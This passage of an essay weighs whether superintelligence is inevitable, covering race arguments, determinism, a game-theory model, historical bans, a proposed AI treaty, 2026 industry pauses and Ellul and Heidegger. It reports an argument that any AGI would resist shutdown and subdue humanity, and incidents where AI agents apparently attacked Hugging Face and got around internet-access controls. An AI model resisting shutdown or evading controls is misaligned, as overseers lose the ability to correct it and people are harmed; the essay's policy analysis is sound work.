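His claim about the effect is more plausible than the analogy. Konstantinou reports a quip by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that Yudkowsky has done more than anyone to accelerate human-level AI. He also reports that Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Thiel, who became their first major investor. The introduction is better evidence than the quip, but it took place at a party after a conference that Yudkowsky had organised, and we cannot tell how much his warnings contributed to it. By then he had been saying for years that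 a badly designed AI would destroy humanity. That warning is conditional, and an ambitious founder could easily hear it as advice to design an AI well.

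## Whether superintelligence will be built whatever anyone does

The warning "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" is useful only if people can lower P(B), the probability that somebody builds superintelligence soon and with present methods. If they can't, the only way left to prevent the catastrophe is to make superintelligence safe, which Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody knows how to do. Some of the people who doubt that anything could lower P(B) run AI companies and look forward to superintelligence, while others dread it and have given up.

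### The race argument

According to the race argument, restraint is useless because a rival will build the technology anyway. Amodei makes this argument in full near the end of the essay in which he attacks doomerism. At the start he calls humanity's encounter with powerful AI a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". He thinks the recipe is so simple that powerful AI almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power, and that its creation was probably inevitable once people invented the transistor. He argues that if one company held back, others would get there nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies did, authoritarian states would carry on. He can't see how anyone would persuade those states to stop, given the technology's value and the lack of any means of enforcement. He concludes that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, is "fundamentally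 untenable".

MIRI's own staff accept much of this. Scher and colleagues, who drafted its international agreement, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they think the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Both sides therefore agree that one company or country achieves little by stopping, but they disagree about whether everybody who matters could stop together.

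Amodei's own plan gives a reason to question his doubts about enforcement. He wants democracies to deny autocracies advanced chips and the machines that make them, which he thinks would slow the autocracies for a few years and let the democracies build more carefully. If a few countries control the chip supply that tightly, inspectors could use that control to check an agreement. Amodei could fairly answer that inspections, unlike export controls, need China's consent. The problem would then be whether China's leaders want an agreement, which probably depends on how dangerous they think superintelligence is.

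The race argument is also self-reinforcing. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk, who has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation, has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. He may well be sincere, but if five executives all reason this way, each gives the other four their reason to continue.

Amodei claims that superintelligence will inevitably be built, but he isn't a fatalist about catastrophe, because he thinks careful work can make the technology much safer.

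### A future that is already written

Amodei's remark about the transistor goes beyond the race argument, since nobody was racing to build AI in 1947. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the three founders of Mechanize who accused Yudkowsky and Soares of telling unfalsifiable stories, defend this larger claim in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever we choose now. They compare this to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but not stop it.

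Barnett and colleagues' main evidence is that inventors often discover the same things at the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. Separate civilisations have also developed similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and a standing army, although the Aztecs' ancestors had been cut off from Europe for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a technology appears soon after its prerequisites do. They estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

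Barnett and colleagues expect readers to object that people have refused some technologies. They answer that refusal is easy when a substitute exists, as coal and gas did for countries that turned away from nuclear power. They think nuclear weapons are a better test because nothing else does the same job, and many countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. American controls on strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years. Human cloning looks like an exception, but they point out that it would take decades to give anyone an advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation.

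The evidence about inventors is good, but it shows only that no single inventor was necessary. If Bell's lawyer hadn't filed the patent application that morning, we would still have telephones. That doesn't tell us what would happen if an enforced ban bound every inventor at once. The evidence is also selective, because we never hear about the inventions that nobody made. Even when a technology does arrive, people influence its form. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* gives the example of household refrigerators, which run on electric motors instead of burning gas because of the electric power industry's influence over consumers decades ago.

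The Aztecs are an awkward example, because they had no steel, gunpowder or ocean-going ships when Cortés arrived. Even if every society eventually develops the same technologies, one can be centuries behind another. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want superintelligence someday, ask for a much shorter delay than that. Barnett and colleagues concede that people can delay a technology or regulate its use. A delay of several decades might be all that the warning requires, so it could be worth heeding even if their thesis is true.

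The thesis is also hard to refute. Its defenders say that nuclear power doesn't count against it because there were substitutes, and that cloning doesn't because too little time has passed. These explanations may be correct, but Barnett and colleagues complained that the theory behind the warnings of doom can be adjusted to fit contrary evidence in much the same way.

Their essay ends by asking who wants to help "accelerate the inevitable" and says the company is hiring. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, sums up their message as "you can't beat them, so you might as well join them". He argues that we can still influence which technologies come first, for example by speeding up protective ones. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, objects that the argument leaves out agency. He admits that humanity is not currently a very coordinated agent, but thinks it is becoming more capable of acting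 on purpose. A civilisation that did so, he thinks, could choose its path through the technology tree. This trend is hard to measure, and a sceptic could point to as many failures of coordination as successes.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe gave determinism a firmer basis in 2015. He observed that scholars mostly use "technological determinism" as a term of criticism, and he wanted to identify the conditions under which it is true. He argued that when societies compete economically and militarily, those that adopt a powerful technology grow stronger, and the rest must copy them or lose out. The technology can spread this way even if nobody wants it to. Dafoe added that much depends on scale, because choices that are visible in a single firm over a few years cancel out across many states over centuries.

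Japan's rulers, for example, restricted firearms and foreign trade for more than two hundred years, while no outside rival seriously threatened them. American warships arrived in 1853, and about fifty years later a modern Japanese navy destroyed a Russian fleet.

But this mechanism depends on somebody surviving to enjoy the advantage. It explains why states end up with technologies that make their owners stronger, but it can't explain in the same way why they would end up with one that kills its owner along with everybody else. States might still build such a technology because they wrongly expected an advantage. They would be less likely to do so if they understood the danger, or if the few competitors that mattered could make a binding agreement to stop.

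### A fatalist in the strict sense

Barnett and colleagues welcome the future they call inevitable. In *Capitalism as the Catalyst for AGI-Induced Human Extinction*, A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, expects an equally fixed future but thinks it will kill us. The essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason at a human level across all domains.

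The writer A. Nobody argues that people can neither stop AGI from being built nor make it safe. In this account, companies that skimp on safety will outperform those that don't, and governments will continue in secret because they will assume their rivals are doing the same. Any AGI with a long-term goal will want to stay switched on, while humans will always want to be able to switch it off, so even a benevolent AGI would have to eliminate or enslave humanity. A. Nobody writes, "The question isn't if this happens, but when."

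This is fatalism as defined here, although the essay isn't entirely consistent. It calls a worldwide moratorium "the only real solution" and "highly unlikely", which isn't the same as impossible, and it allows that a few very rich and powerful people might try to slow things down. It then concludes that there is no realistic way to stop, which slides from the claim that people won't stop to the claim that they can't.

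Some of the supporting claims are also weak. According to A. Nobody, AGI needs no centralised effort, and someone with enough computing power could develop it in a basement. But enough computing power currently means data centres that cost billions of dollars.

A. Nobody makes the game-theoretic claim that each player must act in its own interest even if the outcome is catastrophic for all. A small game shows when that is true.

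### Two states and a machine that may be fatal

Suppose that two states each decide whether to stop or to build. If both stop, each gets 3. If only one builds, it gets 4 for its lead and its rival gets 1. If both build, each gets 2. But with probability *q* the machine proves fatal, in which case everybody gets 0, including a state that stopped. A state's average payoffs are then:

| | Rival stops | Rival builds |
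|---|---|---|
| We stop | 3 | 1 × (1 − *q*) |
| We build | 4 × (1 − *q*) | 2 × (1 − *q*) |

If the rival builds, building is better than stopping for any *q* below 1, because 2 is more than 1 and the danger is the same either way. This is the race argument, and it is correct under the assumption that the rival builds.

If the rival stops, building is better only when

4(1 − *q*) > 3

which means that *q* must be below 1/4. Below that level, building is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both states build. They do this even though both would prefer a world in which both had stopped. When *q* is 0.1, for example, each gets 1.8 when it could have had 3.

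Above 1/4, each state does best by copying the other. If both have stopped, neither gains by starting to build, and if both are building, neither gains by stopping alone. Both situations are stable, so what each state does depends on what it expects of its rival. Let *t* be the probability a state gives to its rival stopping. Stopping is the better choice when

3*t* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *t*) > 4(1 − *q*)*t* + 2(1 − *q*)(1 − *t*)

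which simplifies to *t* > (1 − *q*) / 3*q*.

| Chance that building is fatal (*q*) | Average payoff to a lone builder | Trust needed before stopping is better (*t*) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 | no amount is enough |
| 30% | 2.8 | 78% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 33% |
| 75% | 1.0 | 11% |
| 95% | 0.2 | 2% |

Warnings are meant to raise *q*, but the *q* that matters is the one leaders believe, so even a correct warning changes nothing if they ignore it. It also has to persuade both governments. If one puts *q* at 10 percent, it will build, and the other will then do better by building too, even if it is much more frightened. Verification raises *t* by letting inspectors show each side what the other is doing. Warnings also make verification more effective, because frightened states need less trust.

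Scher and colleagues write that even a 10 percent chance of extinction should be enough to make governments act. With these payoffs, that risk isn't enough, and a treaty would also have to punish a lone builder by at least 0.6, the difference between the 3.6 it would average by building and the 3 it would get if both sides stopped. But these payoffs put extinction only one point below losing the race, which is surely too mild. If leaders valued extinction at −6 instead of 0, a lone builder facing a 10 percent risk would average 4 × 0.9 − 6 × 0.1, or 3. At any greater risk, it would do better to stop if its rival also stopped.

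The game also exposes a problem in A. Nobody's essay. Its author thinks AGI is almost sure to destroy humanity, so *q* is close to 1. It would then be in a state's interest to stop if it saw even a slight chance that its rival would stop too. The argument could still hold if governments never believe in the danger, which is possible but not certain.

When *q* is above 1/4, the belief that everybody will build can cause a race. Amodei calls belief in inevitable doom self-fulfilling, and the same may be true of his belief that building is inevitable. If each government hears from the other side's experts that nobody there will ever stop, *t* falls on both sides and neither stops building.

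Real races differ from this game in many ways. The game assumes, for example, that a second builder adds no danger, and dropping that assumption favours stopping. Suppose a lone builder that can take its time has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, and two builders in a hurry have an 80 percent chance. A state then gets an average payoff of 0.5 by stopping while its rival builds and 0.4 by building too, so it should stop even if its rival won't. People who say "they'll do it anyway" tend to leave out the danger that a second builder adds.

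### Whether the inevitable has a date

Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, thinks the word "inevitable" misleads because it sets no time limit. Almost anything will happen in a million years, including human extinction, but that is no reason to hurry. He compares hurrying for that reason to deciding that since I am going to die someday, I may as well die today. He proposes the term "*n*-inevitable" for something that will happen within *n* years whatever anyone does, and denies that superintelligence is inevitable within ten years.

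His main reason for doubting that superintelligence is inevitable is that so few people can build it. He counts two companies at the frontier, both in the same city, which have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance it slightly. They hire the same few researchers from each other and adopt the same methods in the same years. Only the United States and China, he says, are in the race. He asks, "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" He thinks someone who predicted in the 1950s that nuclear weapons would spread everywhere had a better case, since Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all wanted them.

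Two companies is probably too few, given how close Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese developer is, but his point would still hold if there were six or eight. His claim that AI companies have little political power to resist regulation is more doubtful. Amodei, who runs one of them, says that there are trillions of dollars a year to be made, and that the interests involved make it hard to impose even the simplest restraints.

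The concentration may also be temporary. According to Scher and colleagues, the number of operations needed to train an AI to a given level has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, a training run that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²² in eight and a half years. Borretti's argument is therefore strong for the next few years but weakens after that, unless somebody also slows the research that makes training more efficient.

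He answers the economic argument by saying that humans would not share in the wealth, because superintelligent machines would make us economically useless and then powerless. He adds that modern societies routinely give up valuable things out of caution, citing nuclear power, which he calls effectively illegal everywhere. That is an exaggeration, since China is building dozens of reactors. Barnett and colleagues use the same example, but say societies could forgo nuclear power because it had substitutes. Superintelligence has no full substitute, but narrower AI systems might supply much of what people want from it, such as new medicines, without its dangers.

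Some people worry that China will build superintelligence if the West doesn't. Borretti replies that if we can understand why superintelligence would be catastrophic, so can the Chinese, who don't want to die any more than we do. In the game, this means that both sides can come to hold the same high *q*. He is right that nothing prevents this, but it is much less clear whether it will happen in time.

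Borretti goes further than Yudkowsky and Soares, because he doubts that any superintelligence would turn out well for us. He criticises Soares for calling an aligned superintelligence our best bet for a flourishing universe. On Borretti's view, people would have to refrain from building superintelligence indefinitely, a kind of restraint that Barnett and colleagues think we can't manage.

### Biological weapons and edited babies

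In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. His advisers thought germs added little to a nuclear arsenal, and that further research might give poorer countries a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and came into force three years later. It bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, but does not provide for inspectors.

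The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that served as official keepers of the Biological Weapons Convention. After signing it, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own weapons programme until tens of thousands of people worked on it, many in institutes that posed as civilian laboratories. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Diplomats later tried to add inspections to the treaty, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001.

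The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons and then secretly violated it for nearly two decades. The United States did not restart its own programme, and stopping alone did it little harm because biological weapons never gave the Soviet Union a decisive advantage. A state that secretly built superintelligence might gain such an advantage, or might kill everybody, so cheating on the same scale could be disastrous. But at present it would be harder to hide. A biological weapons laboratory can look just like a vaccine plant, while training a leading AI system takes a data centre with thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity.

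Scientists have been more successful at holding back from editing human embryos, which changes the genes that a child will pass on. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington said that it would be irresponsible to create children from edited embryos until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Three years later, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. No other scientist publicly followed him in the next few years.

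Barnett and colleagues say that any competitive advantage from clones takes a generation to arrive, and they would probably say the same of edited babies. Parents who want to avoid passing on a disease also have an alternative to editing, because clinics can test embryos and choose among them. The restraint may be weakening, since in 2025 American start-ups began raising money to develop embryo editing. But the case counts against the idea that competition always overrides caution, because China, which might have hoped to lead the field, punished the man who had put it in the lead.

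The history of nuclear weapons, which Barnett and colleagues choose as the proper test, supports both sides. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that between fifteen and twenty-five countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Inspections, alliances, pressure and the difficulty of making bomb material kept the number down, although they did not stop North Korea. Limiting nuclear weapons to nine countries is a success, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a policy on superintelligence would fail if even one project built it.

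A ban would have to meet a much higher standard than anything in the historical record, but an imperfect ban could still delay superintelligence for a long time. Suppose five projects could break the ban, and each has a 1 percent chance of doing so in any given year. The chance that the ban holds for the fourteen years to 2040 is 0.99⁷⁰, or about 50 percent. That isn't safe, but it is far better than a near certainty that someone builds superintelligence by 2030.

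### What campaigners have asked for

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who launched his own AI company, xAI, within months. None of the leading companies announced a pause.

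The letter asked companies to trust one another and gave them no means of checking. The agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed in November 2025 is mostly about checking. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit training according to the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Only with approval and monitoring |
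| Below 10²² | Free |

These limits are strict enough that nobody could train the equal of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 from scratch, though people could go on using existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Intelligence agencies and police would locate the world's AI chips, using sales records, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025.

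The coalition would also forbid some research, because better algorithms would otherwise undo the limits on computing. Scher and colleagues call this controversial and normally a bad idea, but they think it is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such work. Against states that refuse to join, the coalition would start with export controls and sanctions and could escalate to other ways of disrupting a project. The halt might last decades, until researchers had a record of solving alignment problems and experts agreed that their methods worked.

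Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposal, people would forgo some benefits of AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspectors might see secrets, and governments could abuse their new surveillance powers. They think a race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of tyranny, because as few as one to ten people could control the most powerful technology in history.

Scher and colleagues believed that their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. But it regulates training much more than use, and they warn that a halt has to come before anyone trains a system that can do much of the work of AI research. After that, governments would also have to control how people run existing models, which would require far more intrusive inspections. That point may be near, since Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI systems might be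 only one or two years from building their own successors without human help. When Scher and colleagues published their proposal in conference proceedings in July 2026, they still wrote that the political will for it did not exist.

That month the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the scenario *AI 2027*, proposed something milder. In its *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this plan "a recommendation, not a prediction", perhaps because of how people read the title *AI 2027*. According to Axios' *First look*, the group's researchers think people can slow superintelligence but not prevent it. They want a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries develop AI gradually and share everything except their models' weights, the numbers that make a trained system work. Outsiders could then check the companies'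 safety claims.

Readers who discussed the plan online disagreed about openness. One feared that somebody would publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, which would make monitoring large data centres useless. This reader wanted to restrict what researchers may tell one another, and to put Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Someone else asked how such a deal could last, since if both governments learned of a very efficient algorithm, each could run it in secret and neither could be sure that the other had not. A co-author of the plan replied that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to harsher measures if the political will appeared.

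In the game, openness raises trust in the short run but makes cheating easier in the long run. Secrecy has the opposite effects, so a deal that depends on it would need another source of trust.

Semafor reported that accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, were dismissing the "doomer" notion that superintelligent AI will inevitably destroy humanity. But the plan ends with people building superintelligence, which would make little sense to recommend if its writers thought superintelligence must destroy us. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." He told Axios that it was still good to recommend what would actually be good, even if the audience was probably not going to listen.

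Workers inside the companies also asked for help planning a slowdown. At the end of July, Nolan (2026) reported their request to Washington in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. A company that slowed alone would lose ground to its competitors, so it makes sense that the workers turned to a government that could bind all the companies.

### The pauses of 2026

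The race argument had already led Anthropic to weaken its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the safety policy it rewrote in February 2026, the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The newsletter Transformer covered the change under the title *The end of voluntary pauses*.

That title was premature. In July, OpenAI found that a swarm of its AI agents had probably carried out an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In late August, Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent got around the controls on its internet access during training, and OpenAI announced a broader pause. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI would resume training only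 when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

These pauses refute the strongest form of the race argument, that competition prevents any company from stopping. They don't refute Amodei's version, since he claimed only that others would catch up. After their own systems misbehaved, the companies stopped for weeks or months. In the game, these incidents raised *q* as years of argument had not, at least for the people closest to them.

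Amodei's position shifted somewhat. In September he published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed independent evaluators working inside the companies, coordination across the industry on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for the others. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, and that Musk wrote "Dario is right". Pacing is much less than stopping, and even in January Amodei had allowed for a slight moderation. But in January he had seen little hope of cooperation with authoritarian states, and now he was asking for it. A few days later Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry had no need to slow down together. Meta had itself delayed a model over safety concerns, but a holdout of its size is enough to make the other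 companies nervous.

Governments could bind the holdouts, but the American president did not want to. CBS News reported that Donald Trump said on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI. That day he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord, unenforceable in court, on internal controls and outside auditors.

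His government was nevertheless talking to China. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The Americans called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither the channel nor the dialogue limits what anyone may train, but Scher and colleagues propose starting with measures that build confidence and transparency and working up to a full agreement, which they say is how arms control has usually developed.

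Arms control has usually developed slowly. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and first agreed to cap their long-range missiles in 1972. If the United States and China took as long, they would reach their first limits on AI in 2035. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not acted.

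## Whether Ellul and Heidegger taught that technology is fate

Barnett and colleagues believe that humanity will develop the same technologies whatever it chooses, and they look forward to the result. Jacques Ellul, a historian and sociologist at the University of Bordeaux, and Martin Heidegger, one of the most influential German philosophers of the last century, have a reputation for believing much the same thing and despairing over it. Many readers conclude from their work that modern technology has escaped human control and that nobody can do anything about it. Campaigners for a pause in AI development seem to have broken with this tradition, since they also fear a technology but have a draft treaty for dealing with it.

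Ellul's main fear was that people would lose their freedom, and Heidegger's was that they would come to see everything, including themselves, as raw material. Either could happen without extinction, in a healthy and peaceful world. So a writer of this kind might be a fatalist about the arrival of the machines, about their effects on us, or about both.

### Technique, its autonomy and its growth

Ellul used "technique" to mean the whole body of efficient methods in every field of life, of which machines are one part. *The Technological Society* (Ellul, 1964) has a long chapter on techniques that work on people, such as propaganda, vocational guidance and organised sport. All these methods share the search for the one best way of getting any result.

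Ellul claimed that technique had become autonomous, meaning that it is governed by its own standard, efficiency, and not by any outside moral or political standard. His example is Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who timed factory workers with a stopwatch and treated the factory as a closed organism and an end in itself. A manager who thinks this way asks only which way of working is fastest, and leaves it to others to ask whether the product is worth making or the work is good for the workers. Ellul saw the same attitude in a remark the French politician Jacques Soustelle made about the atomic bomb: "Since it was possible, it was necessary."

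Ellul also claimed that technique augments itself, so that it now grows almost without decisive human intervention. The internal-combustion engine, for example, made cars and submarines possible, though the people who worked on early engines did not need to have submarines in mind. Each new method can combine with all the earlier ones, so he expected growth to speed up. Ten methods can form 45 pairs, and twenty can form 190. He thought this progress was irreversible within a given civilisation.

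Ellul presented a version of the argument at a conference in 1962. *Confronting the Technological Society* (Matlack 2014) reports that the Jesuit scholar Walter Ong agreed with much of it but complained that Ellul "makes technology a Frankenstein's monster." Ong had a point about the style, since Ellul often writes as though technique had wishes, but his claim can be stated without that language. People make all the choices, and nearly all of them choose the most efficient method available, so the overall result is about as predictable as if nobody had chosen.

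### A conditional at the front of the book

In a foreword to the revised American edition, Ellul denied being a pessimist. He asked readers to keep an unstated assumption in mind throughout the book, that things would go as he described if people did not pull themselves together and assert themselves. He wrote that if each of us gives up responsibility for values and wants only to adapt and succeed, then "everything will happen as I have described it." The determining forces would then become inevitable, which implies that they were not yet so. Buber thought that a prophet's flat announcement of disaster contains an unstated alternative, and Ellul says outright that his book contains one.

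Ellul listed three things that would prove him wrong. A general war might leave survivors but destroy technological society. God might intervene. Or enough people might recognise the threat to their personal and spiritual lives and decide to upset the course of events. Only the last is something people could sensibly set out to do, but it is enough to make his warning conditional.

The last chapter is hard to reconcile with this. Ellul opens it by writing of the technical world, "It is vanity to pretend it can be checked or guided." He then rejects several proposals for regaining control. He says that philosophers who want to do so by adding more "soul" to society understand nothing about technique. Humanists who hope to give it a purpose have "no chance whatsoever of influencing technical evolution". Engineers who propose to master the machines with "thinking machines" are only adding another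 layer of technique. A change of mind since the French edition of 1954 can't explain the conflict, because the chapter discusses magazine articles from 1960, so he was still revising it in the years before the American edition appeared.

Much of the book makes more sense as an argument that people will give up their responsibility. Ellul describes a worker who comes home from a hygienic, well-organised, pointless job. If he thought about his life, he would find that he had never decided anything, so he goes to the cinema and spends two hours imagining that he kills the villain and wins the leading lady. Ellul says that resisting such films takes uncommon spiritual strength or psychological education, which is a pessimistic claim because it implies that few people will resist. In the terms used earlier for Yudkowsky and Soares, Ellul states a condition and explains, over some four hundred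 pages, why he expects it to be met.

Ellul sometimes slides from "they won't" to "they can't", as A. Nobody does about AI. The sentence about vanity is a plain claim of inevitability, and a reader who skipped the foreword would have no reason to read it otherwise. His conference paper has the same two sides. Matlack summarises it as arguing that technique suppresses the conditions under which a solution seems possible. Yet Ellul ended the paper by listing what a solution would require, including an accurate diagnosis, an end to the popular worship of technical progress, and real conversation between technicians and their critics.

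### Ellul's politics and his hope

The list contains no law and no treaty. In *The Political Illusion* (published in French in 1965), Ellul argued that politicians decide less and less, because on important matters they follow experts, who follow efficiency. Citizens who look to the state for rescue therefore strengthen what they want to escape. He did not trust revolutionaries much more than ministers. In a 1969 passage reprinted in Autonomies' *Jacques Ellul the necessary revolution* (2023), he wrote that a revolution must act against institutions and also against each person's own behaviour and beliefs, to free people from myths of money, nation, work, the state "or of socialism". EBSCO notes his best-known political claim, that anarchy and Christianity have the same goal.

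Hope, as Ellul understood it, did not depend on the odds. In a 1972 book on hope in a time when God seems absent, he distinguished it from the ordinary expectation that things will work out. He thought hope in the proper sense begins where no way out is visible. The smoker's brother hides the cigarettes because he believes it will help a little, and Yudkowsky measures dignity in bits of probability, but Ellul thought a Christian should go on acting without any such estimate.

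Ellul was also politically active, as a leader in the French resistance and then in Bordeaux politics after the war. In the 1970s he and his friend Bernard Charbonneau campaigned against the state's plans to develop the Aquitaine coast for tourism. A fatalist might do all this out of duty, but people rarely campaign against a development they believe they cannot influence.

Around the start of the 1980s, Ellul thought that small computers might let people decentralise work and turn technical society in another direction. By 1988, in *The Technological Bluff*, he had concluded that the chance was gone and that the technical system had permanently escaped human direction. That sounds like fatalism, though he based it on one missed opportunity. His conditional warning seems to have turned into fatalism as time ran out, a possibility raised earlier about Yudkowsky and Soares.

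### Enframing and destining

Heidegger thought that criticism of machines and methods started too late. His lecture *The Question Concerning Technology*, first published in 1954, is about how things appear to us before we choose any method. He describes how a power station on the Rhine makes the river appear as a supplier of water pressure, which turns turbines to generate current on demand. He grants that the Rhine is still a river in a landscape, but as something for the holiday industry to order up for tour groups.

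"Enframing" is Heidegger's word for the modern way in which everything, including people, appears as stock to be ordered. In *The Question Concerning Technology*, he writes that enframing "sets upon man" and puts him in the position of revealing the world as "standing-reserve", a supply kept on call. An office that calls its staff human resources gives a fair idea of what he meant.

"Destining" is Heidegger's word for how such a way of seeing reaches an age, and the German, *Geschick*, is related to the verb for sending. Medieval Christians saw the things around them as God's creations without anyone having decided that they should. Heidegger says that human activity plays a part in this kind of change, but that the change does not happen "decisively through man." We find ourselves already inside enframing, so it is always too late to ask how we should enter into a relationship with it. But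 he thinks it is never too late to notice that we are inside it.

This sounds like fate, and Heidegger saw that readers would think so. He writes, "But that destining is never a fate that compels," and separates his view from the common talk of technology as the fate of our age, where "fate" means an unalterable course. He says that we are not confined to pushing on blindly with technology or, "what comes to the same thing", rebelling helplessly against it and cursing it as the devil's work. He groups these two responses together because both react to technology without understanding what it is.

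Heidegger is much less encouraging about what anyone could do. In *The Turning*, he denies that we are helplessly delivered over to technology and says the truth is "the direct opposite". But a page later he says that technology "will never allow itself to be overcome by men". On his account, enframing can give way only when another destining arrives. That will happen suddenly, nobody can predict it, and knowing the date would be ruinous for us. Still, the change can't come without people's cooperation. He compares it to getting over grief. A widow can't decide when her mourning will end, though she can do things that let the grief pass or keep it from passing. He concludes that before asking "What shall we do?" we should ask "How must we think?"

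Heidegger was blunter in a 1955 speech in his home town, where he said that no group of statesmen, scientists and technicians, and no conference of business leaders, "can brake or direct the progress of history in the atomic age." He came close to denying that anybody can lower P(B). He advised his listeners to use technical devices but to stay detached enough to put them down.

### "Only a god can still save us"

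The remark that contributed most to Heidegger's reputation as a fatalist comes from a 1966 interview with the magazine *Der Spiegel*. He gave the interview on the understanding that it would appear only after his death, and it was published in 1976, five days after he died. He said that neither philosophy nor any other merely human effort could directly change the present state of the world, and that "only a god can still save us." He said people could prepare, through thinking and poetry, for the god to appear or to stay away.

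In the same interview he said that he did not regard our situation in the technological world as an inescapable destiny, and that the task of thinking was to help people towards a satisfactory relationship with technology. The two statements can be made consistent if we compare humanity to a patient waiting for a heart transplant. The patient can't produce a donor, but he can keep himself fit enough for the operation, and a donor will be no use to him if he doesn't. Someone who believes this is not a fatalist about the patient, though he thinks the patient can't save himself.

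As an answer to a practical question, though, it is alarmingly vague, because people who are told to prepare themselves, but not for what, have little help in recognising the wrong saviour. Heidegger, who had joined the Nazi party in 1933 and run Freiburg University under its rule, went on to say that National Socialism had moved in the direction of such a relationship, but that its people were too poor at thinking.

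### Feenberg's criticism

The philosopher Andrew Feenberg has made the best-known case that Ellul and Heidegger leave no room for reform, which Lewin (2006) summarises and replies to in *Freedom and Destiny in the Philosophy of Technology*. Feenberg divides theories of technology into two camps. Instrumentalists think technology is a neutral tool, while substantivists, among whom he counts Ellul and Heidegger, think it carries its own values and reshapes society around them. Feenberg agrees that technology embodies values and thinks its present ones are undemocratic. But he thinks Ellul greatly overstated its autonomy, and that substantivists rule out any active programme of reform.

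One of Feenberg's examples is the steamboat boiler. Exploding boilers killed or injured more than 5,000 people on American steamboats between 1816, when reformers first proposed safety rules, and 1852, when the government imposed rules that worked. Owners had objected to the cost. After the rules came in, engineers built thicker boilers with safety valves, and people soon came to think of these features as part of what a boiler is. Feenberg argues that voters and legislators had changed what counted as a better boiler, whereas Ellul might say that engineers had only found a better technique.

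Defenders of Heidegger have mostly replied that Feenberg was wrong to class him as a substantivist. Lewin argues that Heidegger describes the framework within which people interpret the world, which limits what we can see without dictating what we do. A substantivist, by contrast, would move the power of decision from people to machines. *Das Gestell and Human Autonomy*, an undergraduate thesis by Peck (2015), argues that enframing threatens human autonomy but can never wipe it out. Feenberg reads Heidegger as advising passive acceptance of technology, but Peck thinks that anyone who passively accepted it would be failing to question it, and questioning is the one thing Heidegger asks for.

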